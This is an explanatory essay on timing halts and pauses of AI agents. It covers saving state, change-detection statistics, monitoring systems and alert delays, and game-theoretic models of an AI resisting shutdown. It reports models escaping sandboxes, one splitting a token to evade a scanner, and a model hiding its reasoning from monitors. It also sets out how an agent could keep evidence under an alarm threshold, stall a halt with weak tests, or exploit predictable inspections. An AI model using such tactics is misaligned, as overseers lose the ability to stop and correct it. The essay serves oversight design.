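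The interrupted agents also took about as many actions as the uninterrupted ones, which suggests that they built on their earlier work instead of starting over. The amount of text they wrote varied more, with Opus 4.5 producing about 138 extra tokens (words or parts of words) per task and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1,700. But the comparison runs never received the missing requirement, so the results show that agents can use late information, but not how much they lost from the interruption itself.

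### What a pause has to save

Saving an agent's conversation is not enough to make a pause harmless. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. One group saves the conversation, the agent's progress and its pending steps, but not its files or running programs. An agent restored this way may have notes about a file that has since changed or a program that is no longer running.

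One remedy is to save an agent's files and the memory of its running programs at the same moment, so that the two always match. *DeltaBox* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that does this. It copies only what has changed since the last save, and it restores an earlier state in under two milliseconds on average. At that speed, an agent could save its state often without noticeable delay.

Another remedy is to pause only between actions, when there is less to save. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when it is safe to close an agent's workspace and rebuild it later:

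- The conversation and the record of progress are stored outside the workspace.
- No later action depends on a program that an earlier one left running.
- All files that later actions need are in designated folders.
- The current action, and every program it started, has ended, and its result is on record.

If a run breaks any of these conditions, for example because the agent has started a server it still needs, TenonAgent keeps the workspace open.

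An overseer can pause a system immediately or let it finish its current action first. Waiting makes a clean restart more likely, but it lets that action take effect. Waiting is reasonable while an agent is reading a file, but not while it is sending one to an unknown address.

Actions still in progress are the hardest to recover. Suppose an agent has asked a bank to pay an invoice, and someone halts the run before the bank replies. When the agent resumes, the bank may pay twice if the agent repeats the request, or never pay if the agent skips it. If the bank supports it, developers can attach a unique label to each payment so that the bank recognises a repeat.

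Commonly used frameworks for building agents don't handle resumed runs consistently. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five and found that no two behaved alike. According to CrewAI's documentation, a resumed run won't repeat completed work, but in the tests it did. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a planned interruption, but it repeated some after Khan killed the program. An overseer who kills the program because that is fastest may therefore cause the agent to repeat a payment when the run resumes.

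Khan also found that when several processes resumed the same paused step at once, the approved action usually ran once for each of them, even though a human had approved it only once. Khan wrote a fix that lets only one process continue. The tests used scripted tasks with no language model. Khan, an independent researcher, has not yet released the code, so other people still need to check the results.

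The saved state also includes the agent's permissions, and restoring those exactly can be a mistake. If the research group paused its agent to remove network access, an exact restore would give the access back. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a safer design, in which a new copy started from a saved state discards pending actions and any expired or revoked permissions, and can't bring a revoked permission back.

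Saving an agent's state does not stop the outside world from changing. During a pause, a colleague may edit the shared data, a login may expire, or a customer may cancel an order. The agent has to check which of its notes are still true before acting on them. Someone can tell it what has changed, but late information of this kind led to self-doubt in Wu and colleagues' tests. Zou and colleagues' results are more encouraging, although their websites also stayed the same while the agent was interrupted. Neither experiment shows how well an agent resumes its work after other people have kept working overnight.

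### Ideas that outlive the run

An idea can remain useful even if nobody resumes the run that produced it. PowerCool, the learning-rate schedule from the NanoGPT case, stayed in use after OpenAI closed the public submission. Six later records cite the submission, ranging from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890. One came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the same benchmark. Opus used the discovery in its entry and credited the source.

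Stopping a system after it has made a discovery need not destroy the discovery's value. A learning-rate schedule is short enough to write down, and other people can use it without the run that produced it. It didn't have to become public to survive, because a copy on Slack, where the model was supposed to post its results, would have preserved the method just as well. Having an agent regularly record its findings outside the run takes little effort and reduces what a later halt would lose, though it can't preserve what the agent would have found next.

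The case also shows that nobody can recall a release. This one contained a faster way to train a small model, but the same would be true of a submission containing customer records or stolen passwords.

The citations don't show how much of the later improvement came from PowerCool, and the account comes from OpenAI itself. But the run of records illustrates how quickly a saved state can go out of date. An agent paused when the record was 3,030 steps and resumed after the last of these entries would be trying to beat a target that others had already passed.

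### The people who depend on the system

Halting a whole model, as OpenAI later did with this one, also stops the work of people whose runs were going well. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) considers how businesses could be affected if American law required developers to be able to cut off their models. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, warns that work built around a model could stop overnight. Darren Guccione, of Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives. These are predictions from people who sell security products, and the article gives no figures for losses.

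These losses still matter to the decision because the earlier expected-value model counted only the agent's own work. In that model, pausing for the weaker inspection was worth about 42 units more than letting the system run. Pausing would no longer be worthwhile if other people lost more than that. ITPro's contributors recommend that companies list the work that depends on each model and prepare a fallback for the most important parts. These preparations reduce the harm from a false stop, so an overseer can reasonably halt the system on weaker evidence.

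Frequent false stops may also weaken safeguards. The security company Check Point warns that users will eventually find ways around a system that interrupts their work too readily, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. This is plausible, but Check Point is promoting an alternative, in which software blocks a dangerous action and offers the agent a safer one. The company says that in its own experiments this stopped attacks about as well as blocking alone, while agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no protection. The reported results give some support for milder steps than a full halt, but they concern only the agents, so they don't show how users respond to repeated false stops.

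Under OpenAI's monitoring arrangement, the user decides whether a paused session continues, so the problem could arise without anyone disabling a safeguard. If 19 of every 20 pauses are false, as in the earlier model, a user who always continues without looking will be right 95% of the time and will save the effort of checking. By the time a pause is justified, that user may have stopped reading the alerts. OpenAI doesn't report how often users override the monitor or how carefully they look first. Comparing those habits between teams that see many false stops and teams that see few would be a much better test of Check Point's claim.

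## Warning signs and how early they arrive

An alert can be correct and still come too late. In the expected-value model, a system was either sound or unsound for the whole run, but many failures begin partway through. An agent may work normally for two days, run into a barrier and start looking for a way around it. Nobody knows beforehand when that will happen, and the agent's first few actions afterwards may look much like the ones before.

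Statisticians study how to notice such a shift soon without raising many false alarms, a problem they call quickest change detection. They developed much of the theory for factories, where a machine slips out of adjustment and an inspector sees only slightly more faulty parts than usual.

### Adding up the evidence

The best-known method for detecting a change in behaviour is the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). It keeps a running total of the evidence that a change has occurred.

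Suppose a simple monitor flags any action that touches an unapproved file or address. A sound agent does this innocently in 1% of its actions and a misbehaving one in 8% (both figures are invented). The overseer then proceeds as follows:

1. Score each action by taking the natural logarithm of how much likelier it is from a misbehaving agent than from a sound one. A flagged action is eight times as likely, so it scores ln 8, or +2.08. An unflagged action is slightly less likely (92% against 99%), so it scores −0.07.
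2. Add the score to the running total.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total has reached a chosen threshold, here 9.21.

In symbols, with f₀ and f₁ for the probability of the latest action from a sound and a misbehaving agent,

new total = max(0, old total + ln(f₁/f₀))

| Next actions | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 unflagged | −2.20 | 0 (reset) |
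| 1 flagged | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| 12 unflagged | −0.88 | 1.20 |
| 1 flagged | +2.08 | 3.28 |
| 2 unflagged | −0.15 | 3.13 |
| 3 flagged | +6.24 | 9.37 (alarm) |

Five flags within 19 actions trigger the alarm, but five spread evenly over several hundred actions would not, because the unflagged actions between them would bring the total back to zero.

Without the reset, a sound agent's total would fall by about 52 over a thousand actions. If the agent then began to misbehave, the total would take more than 500 further actions just to get back to zero, so a long good record would delay the overseer in noticing the change.

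The mathematician Albert Shiryaev published a Bayesian version in 1963. It tracks p, the probability that the behaviour has already changed, and raises the alarm when p passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how costly a false alarm is compared with each action of delay. The overseer also has to estimate how likely the change is to begin at any given action. Before each action, the overseer raises p slightly to allow for a change that has only just begun, and afterwards updates it by Bayes' rule:

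new p = p × f₁ / (p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀)

If the chance of a change is 1 in 10,000 at each action, p settles at about 0.13% during a long quiet stretch. One flagged action raises it to 1.1%, a second in a row raises it to 8%, and a third to 42%. In the expected-value model with the weaker inspection, pausing was the best choice when p was between about 1% and 23%. On these numbers, one flag would just barely justify a pause, and three in a row would justify a shutdown.

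But the 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and an overseer who guesses 1 in 1,000 gets a p of 10% after one flag. CUSUM doesn't need this estimate, so it is more practical when nobody has records of how often agents go wrong.

### How long the alarm takes

In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how quick any such method can be. He judged each rule by its worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment after the least helpful observations. For CUSUM the average delay is then roughly

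delay ≈ ln(G)/D

G is the average number of actions between false alarms. D is the evidence gained per action, measured as the average score once the agent is misbehaving. In the example, D is 8% × 2.08 − 92% × 0.07, or about 0.1. Lorden also showed that no other rule can shorten this delay by more than a proportion that shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer.

| Average actions between false alarms (G) | Delay when D = 0.1 | Delay when D = 0.2 |
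|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 actions | 25 actions |
| 10,000 | 92 actions | 46 actions |
| 1,000,000 | 138 actions | 69 actions |

Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average number of actions between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Making them a hundred times rarer, from one per 10,000 actions to one per million, adds only 46 actions. For the same reason, tolerating more false alarms doesn't speed up detection much.

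Suppose serious harm occurs 50 actions after the behaviour changes. With D at 0.1, an overseer who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 actions will detect the change after 92 actions on average, which is 42 too late. Cutting that delay to 50 actions would mean accepting a false alarm about every 150 actions, or about 67 in a run of 10,000.

Better evidence helps more. If the monitor flagged 12% of the misbehaving agent's actions instead of 8%, without flagging sound agents more often, D would rise to about 0.19 and the delay would fall to 47 actions. Cutting mistaken flags from 1% to 0.3% would help about as much. But 47 is an average, so many alarms would still come after the fiftieth action. If harm can happen this quickly, the overseer can't rely on an alarm alone, so the harness has to block dangerous actions or hold them for approval. The same applies to harm that takes a single action,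 such as sending a confidential file, because there may be no earlier evidence to add up.

These figures are approximate. A threshold of ln(G) guarantees at least G actions between false alarms on average, and usually gives more. An overseer who tunes the threshold on recorded runs could therefore lower it somewhat and shorten the delay.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the overseer knows what misbehaviour looks like. If a misbehaving agent triggers the flag on only 2% of its actions, twice the normal rate, its average score is below zero, so the total keeps returning to zero and the alarm could take thousands of actions to sound. The basic theory also assumes that actions are independent and that good behaviour stays the same over time, but an agent's behaviour changes for good reasons when it moves from reading documents to running code. An agent that knows the rule may also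 keep its total below the threshold.

### A measured warning of 3.7 steps

CUSUM detects a change that has already happened. A monitor can also try to predict harm from an agent's current state and raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built such a monitor for leaks made up of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might read customer records, save them to a working file and email the team a summary that still contains the raw records.

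The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent reaches "violated" once it has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

Dhodapkar and Pishori used recorded runs to estimate how often an agent at each level moves to each of the others at its next step. About 13% of steps from the mild level went straight to a violation. Combining these probabilities gives the chance of a violation within five steps, and the monitor raises an alarm if that chance is too high. They calculated this chance separately for each type of task because it varied widely. From the mild level, it was 85% in research and communication tasks but below 5% in system administration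 and debugging.

The study covered 357 runs of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 40 simulated tasks, with 72 of the runs kept for the test. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 test runs that contained a violation (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 83–99% for detection and 5–27% for false alarms.

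A smaller model, Claude Haiku, did much worse when the researchers asked it to judge each action separately. It caught 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. Also showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 58% and 47%, without making it much better at distinguishing violations from safe runs.

The headline figure is less impressive because the type of task alone predicts violations about as well as the monitor does. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs did. An overseer who ignored the agent's behaviour could flag every run in the first two categories before the agent's first step. This would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

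The labels also favour the monitor, because it tracks the agent's risk level with largely the same rules the researchers used to decide which runs contained a violation, whereas Haiku had to use its own judgement. Those rules also don't take account of what an email contains, so a run could count as a violation even if the agent had carefully removed the private details before sending one. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks.

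Just over half of the test runs contained a violation, far more than most companies would tolerate. If only 5% did, as in the expected-value model, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 47 correct alarms and 112 false ones in every 1,000 runs. That could be acceptable for brief pauses but would be a poor basis for shutdowns.

A warning of 3.7 steps is useful mainly to software. The monitor's check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, so a harness could pause the agent before its next action. A person who had to open a log and work out what was happening would often be too late. For tasks like these, it makes sense to hold outgoing messages from the start, since the type of task already shows where the danger is.

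### Alerts within half an hour

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. The activity may have begun some time before the system surfaced it. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

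The teams can therefore pause without proving that something is wrong, which makes a late stop less likely. But the whole process can take an hour after the activity surfaces, enough time for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 360 actions. The model in the NanoGPT case needed about an hour to get out of its sandbox, so an alert that met the target might have come in time to prevent the upload, or just too late.

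OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The company limits the extra computing by checking in stages, which it describes further in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). Detectors called activation probes, which need little computing, look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look worrying.

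This arrangement makes good use of weak evidence. A false alarm from a probe uses only some extra computing, so OpenAI can set the probes to be very sensitive and pause only when a case still looks concerning after closer inspection. The company also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the October post. This gives it some chance of finding what the probes miss.

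The same post reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face through its new system. These monitors had been off during the attack. In the replay, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The post also reports that in September, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

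The replay is the weaker evidence, because OpenAI built the new system after the attack and knew what it had to catch. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result. The September case was real, but it is a single success, and undetected failures would not appear in a list of such cases. OpenAI gives no detection rates in the post. It concedes in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to find.

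Delay can also build up before any detector checks the activity. For its most advanced training runs and for internal use of its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and has the reviewing model check each agent at the end of a turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn is the work an agent does between user messages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

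Checking at fixed intervals is a clear improvement. The research groups METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the internal monitoring and found that it ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the check indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

### How people interrupt agents

Outside the AI companies, the person using an agent is often the only one watching it. Anthropic studied how people oversee Claude Code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code asks for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user turns on automatic approval.

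New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. One plausible explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and instead step in when they see something they dislike.

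In covering the study, Blockchain News emphasizes that experienced users interrupt more, while The Decoder emphasizes that they don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns run without interrupting.

Neither rate measures how well users supervised the agent. An interruption rate of 9% is consistent with both excellent and very poor supervision, because the figures don't show how many interruptions were false stops or how many harmful actions users didn't interrupt. They also don't separate interruptions that prevent damage from those that correct a misunderstanding or ask for a different colour on a web page.

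The comparison between new and experienced users is also hard to interpret. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten. They may also set harder tasks, which give them more to interrupt. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may only replace refusals. The study, as reposted by The Greek Courier, suggests that part of the rise in automatic approval reflects users changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

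A better study would sample both interrupted and uninterrupted turns and have experts judge whether each should have been stopped, and when. It would give rates for late stops and false stops, which an overseer needs to choose a rule.

### Why people miss warnings

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code now exceed half an hour. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025.

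Asking for approval at every step doesn't necessarily keep the user attentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Approval requests therefore work best when they are few and each concerns an action that matters.

Even attentive readers find hidden misbehaviour hard to spot. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that people who spent an average of 103 minutes reading the record of a run scored 0.65 at telling sabotage from honest work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AI monitor scored 0.87.

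Noticing the problem isn't always enough either. Perez recounts that at the escalator station near Boston, two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and then moved on, even though the stop button was right there. An alert could fail in the same way if it describes a danger without presenting the halt as an obvious next step.

### Reading the model's reasoning

AI monitors don't get tired, but they depend on what the agent shows them. Much of their evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves that intention out.

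By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is a step backwards. The company used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether the model could control its own written reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra altered it as instructed 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports. When the testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning at all, so the monitor could check only its actions.

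A model that can alter its reasoning on request doesn't necessarily do so in ordinary work. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but a model that reveals less would also produce fewer flags, so the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Losing this evidence can delay an alarm as well as prevent it. If written reasoning supplied half of the evidence per action in the CUSUM example, losing it would cut D from 0.1 to 0.05. At one false alarm per 10,000 actions, the delay would double from 92 actions to 184. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's warning that if future models decline in the same way, the company could soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors.

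Using the alarms to train the model could make them less reliable. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up, as OpenAI has observed in earlier work. According to Diario TI, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off a monitor. This gives up an easy way to discourage bad behaviour, but it seems the right choice as long as people still rely on the alarms to decide when to halt the system.

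Monitors can also use evidence other than what a model writes. Activation probes measure its internal activity, although OpenAI is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Other monitors, such as Dhodapkar and Pishori's, track only actions. An agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning, but to send a file it still has to make a request that the harness can record. However, evidence from actions may arrive only one step before the harm, or along with it.

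### Pausing first and reviewing afterwards

If people can't watch an agent reliably, one option is to have a monitor pause it automatically. The reviewer then doesn't need to catch the right moment, and if nobody answers an alert, the agent pauses instead of continuing to work unsupervised.

OpenAI's staffing shows why this is attractive. Diario TI reports that because false alarms are common, the company pages staff at any hour only for its most advanced training runs. For most other activity, alerts reach people during working hours, and for internal use of Codex, OpenAI has switched off paging. It is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would have little effect during working hours but could matter a great deal at night or on weekends.

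Automatic pauses make false alarms more disruptive, because each one interrupts work. The logarithm in Lorden's formula helps here, since making false alarms much rarer adds only a little delay. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day. At one false alarm per 10,000 actions, its staff would have 100 needless pauses to review every day. At one per million, they would have one, but the alarm would take 46 more actions to detect an agent that really had gone wrong. That extra delay is worth accepting for harm that builds up over thousands of actions. For harm that takes 50 actions, both settings are too slow, so the company would do better to block the dangerous actions and set the alarm for slower problems.

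More time alone won't make the review good. Scale AI's readers spent well over an hour and a half on each run and still did poorly, so a reviewer probably needs more than the raw record. OpenAI's investigating agent can help by reconstructing what happened and running code to test an explanation. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent missed, so the reviewer should at least check the few actions that the decision to resume depends on.

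## Timing a halt when the other side can respond

The alarms in the previous section work because a misbehaving agent leaves more traces than a sound one. An agent that knows the stopping rule might leave no extra traces until it is too late to halt it. If its actions look exactly like a sound agent's until then, each action scores ln 1, or zero, in the CUSUM example. The evidence per action, D, is also zero, so Lorden's formula for the detection delay, ln(G)/D, gives no finite value however many false alarms the overseer accepts.

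### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the extreme case the treacherous turn. An AI system cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it becomes more capable, but once it is strong enough, it starts pursuing its own goals without warning. In Bostrom's story, people have watched automated cars and military robots become safer as they became smarter, and researchers have tested a new system in a sandbox with excellent results. They release it because all their evidence suggests it is safe.

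A good record is weaker evidence that a system is sound than it seems. Suppose 5% of systems are unsound. Half of these would misbehave during a month's trial, and the other half would behave well until nobody could halt them. A clean month lowers the probability that a system is unsound from 5% to about 2.6%, because the trial exposes the first half. Ten more clean months leave it at 2.6%, because the remaining unsound systems would misbehave only once nobody could halt them.

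Bostrom adds two variants that also make inspection harder. In the first, a system expects its programmers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It could then accept being shut down, and even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust its successor more. In the second, the system's goal is to make a sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. Even a perfect inspection before that point would find no hidden plan, because the system would not have formed one yet.

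This is a thought experiment, and some behaviour seen so far looks quite different. For instance, when OpenAI's model split a login token to get past a scanner, it told the user what it was doing. But openness in current systems is weak evidence against the argument, because the systems the argument concerns would also look good beforehand. So bad behaviour can't be the only reason to halt. An overseer can also schedule a pause whenever a system is about to gain a new permission or has become much more capable, whatever its record. Most of these pauses will be false stops, but people can plan for them and keep them short.

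### When resisting a halt would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that cares only about its own future reward. It earns r at each step while it runs, and a reward one step later is worth γ times as much to it, where γ is less than 1. At each step, people shut it down for good with probability s. (Saklakov writes p for this, but here p already stands for the probability that a system is unsound.) The system can also take control once, at a cost of C, after which nobody can shut it down. The two choices are worth

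cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

taking control = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

The system gains by taking control when the second value is larger. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking control is worth 99 − C, so the system gains by taking control if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient system, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, C would have to be less than about 3.7.

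Applying the formula to other shutdown risks, with γ still at 0.99, shows how strongly they affect the result.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which taking control pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None (it doesn't pay even if free) |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |

An overseer who shuts systems down more readily thus gives this kind of system more to gain by resisting. Pauses give it far less to gain. Saklakov's model includes only permanent shutdowns, but it is easy to extend to pauses. If the overseer has a 1% chance at each step of pausing the system for one step, and always lets it resume, cooperating is worth slightly more than 99, and the system gains nothing by taking control, even if there is no penalty for doing so. With ten-step pauses, it gains by taking control only if the penalty is less than about 8. A system that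 expects pauses to end in shutdown has no such reason to cooperate, so the overseer's record of resuming sound systems matters.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead led to shutdown, a system facing the 1% shutdown risk would need a better than 51% chance of success to benefit from trying, even if trying had no other drawback. Anything that makes success less certain, such as keeping the off switch on equipment the system can't reach, reduces the incentive to try.

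Saklakov also assumes that waiting never raises the chance of success or lowers the penalty for trying, so the system either tries to take control at the first step or never does. This leaves out the treacherous turn. Suppose instead that an attempt has a 30% chance of success now and a 90% chance from 20 steps onwards, with no penalty for trying. Acting now is worth about 30 to the system and cooperating forever about 50. Cooperating for 20 steps and then acting is worth about 76, and an overseer would see only cooperation during those 20 steps.

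If the overseer raises the shutdown risk in this example from 1% to 10%, waiting is worth only about 17 to the system, so its best choice is to act at once. The stricter rule provokes a takeover attempt, but it also cuts the chance of a successful takeover from about 74% to 30%, because the system acts before it is strong. A rule that gives a system more reason to resist can therefore still be safer, depending on how quickly the system is gaining strength and how much harm a failed attempt would do.

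The reward in the model also continues forever. A system with only ten steps of work left would get more from cooperating (about 9.2) than from taking control (about 8.6). And the model covers only systems that put their own reward first, which designers may be able to avoid building. For example, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

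Saklakov's formula doesn't support his broader claim that almost any system without a built-in aversion to seizing power has a positive incentive to do so. His own examples include systems that would lose by taking control, because they give too little weight to the future or because the downsides are too large.

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the system or shut it down first, and the system can cooperate or fight. If the system would lose nothing by fighting, he argues, no stable peace is possible, because people who expect an attack will shut the system down before it happens. The argument requires each side to know the other's incentives, and Saklakov warns that checking an advanced system's incentives may be computationally infeasible. The argument also limits people to full trust or permanent shutdown. If they could also pause the system or remove a permission, they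 wouldn't have to choose between those two while still unsure.

### How useful results can buy time

A system can postpone a halt without resisting it by seeming close to an important result, which gives the overseer a good reason to wait. In the expected-value model, running an unsound system for an hour causes an average loss of 100 units. If sound and unsound systems both produce 10 units an hour, continuing for another hour is better than shutting down when p, the probability that the system is unsound, is below 10%. If the overseer instead expects a result worth 50 units in the next hour, the limit rises to 50%.

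Waiting is sensible if the result is real. But the system often controls what it reports and when, and the same argument for waiting one more hour can be repeated every hour. If the result never arrives, the overseer has accepted the risk of waiting without getting any benefit.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a biased adviser controls what a decision-maker learns. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) consider an adviser who wants to delay an irreversible decision and can choose which tests to run, but can't hide or falsify the results. One example is a drug company that wants to keep a product on the market while the US Food and Drug Administration considers a recall.

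In an invented example of the delay, a decision-maker gains 1 unit by leaving a sound product on sale and loses 3 by leaving an unsound one on sale. Withdrawing the product is worth 0, so withdrawal is better when the probability that the product is unsound exceeds 25%. That probability is now 40%.

1. With no further information, the decision-maker withdraws the product.
2. The adviser therefore offers a test that never flags a sound product but catches only half of the unsound ones.
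3. There is a 20% chance that the test finds a fault, in which case the decision-maker withdraws the product.
4. Otherwise, the probability that it is unsound falls to exactly 25%. Waiting is now as good as withdrawing, and the decision-maker waits.
5. Later the stakes rise, so that an unsound product would cost 4 units. The limit falls to 20%, and the decision-maker is again about to act.
6. The adviser offers another weak test, which catches a quarter of the remaining unsound products. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to exactly 20%, and the decision-maker waits again.

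The product was certain to be withdrawn at the start, but it now has a 75% chance of surviving both tests. The decision-maker gains nothing on average, because each reassuring result makes waiting only as good as withdrawing. A complete test at the start would have been worth 0.6 units. Orlov and colleagues call this method "pipetting" because the adviser releases information a drop at a time, and only when the decision-maker is about to act.

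The adviser would do better still by promising a complete test later, because a decision-maker who expects to learn the truth soon has a reason to wait. But an adviser who always wants more delay will have no reason to keep the promise, so the decision-maker ignores it. The promise is credible if the two sides' interests are close enough. For example, a drug company may want a recall later than the regulator does but still want one if the drug is bad enough. Such a company will run the full test when the evidence becomes serious, so the regulator gains by waiting for it. Orlov and colleagues find that the decision-maker benefits from the adviser's information only when the adviser's bias is small.

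A firm can also make the promise credible by giving the trials to an outside contractor. The model predicts that such trials will be more informative on average than the firm's own but will come later. Orlov and colleagues' evidence from drug recalls is anecdotal. Binding promises may matter less in other settings. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds that a sender who likes delay, or at least doesn't mind it, can get the same outcome without binding promises that it would choose with them, though simply recommending that the other side keep waiting isn't always enough.

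Orlov and colleagues don't apply their model to AI, so its relevance to halting AI systems is an inference. The model most closely fits an agent that chooses which tests to run on its own work and would rather keep running. After a worrying log entry, the agent might offer a check that would probably find nothing wrong, then offer another when the overseer becomes worried again. It wouldn't need to lie, and each check would provide real evidence. An agent that could also falsify or withhold results would be in a stronger position than the adviser in the model.

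An overseer can weaken this tactic by choosing the tests or having someone independent choose them. If a thorough test is available, pausing to run it is usually better than accepting several partial ones. Useful ideas need a different remedy, because they change how much the run is worth regardless of what they show about its soundness. The overseer can have the agent record its results outside the run, and can also decide in advance how much extra time to allow for a promising result.

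### Inspections at random times

A system that knows when the next inspection will come has a period in which nobody is looking. Suppose a harmful act needs nine uninterrupted hours, and the overseer inspects the system every ten hours. If the system starts just after an inspection, the act always fits before the next one. If the overseer instead gives each hour an independent 10% chance of inspection, the act escapes with probability

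0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

The random and fixed schedules both average one inspection every ten hours, so they are equally disruptive on average. The random schedule may also deter a system that fears being caught. Under the fixed schedule, no penalty can deter an act that is certain to go undetected.

This assumes that every inspection during the act reveals it. If each inspection has only a 60% chance of doing so, the chance of discovery is 6% an hour, and the act goes undetected about 57% of the time. More frequent inspections would help, but even if they were perfect, cutting the chance of missing the act from 39% to 10% would take an inspection in about 23% of hours, more than twice as many as before.

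Regular inspections work better than random ones when the harm comes from an ordinary fault that begins at an arbitrary moment. A nine-hour fault would escape the fixed inspections only 10% of the time, because it would have to begin in the hour right after an inspection. It would escape the random ones 39% of the time. Since random inspections are still better against an opponent that may know the schedule, an overseer who worries about both can set a maximum gap between inspections and add random ones within it.

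A random schedule can still leave predictable gaps. A company might inspect during one random hour in each ten-hour block because that is easier to staff, but if the inspection comes in the first hour, the other nine are certain to have none. If each hour has its own independent chance of inspection, a recent inspection doesn't make the next hour any safer for the system.

None of this helps with an act that takes a few seconds, which the harness still has to block or hold for approval.

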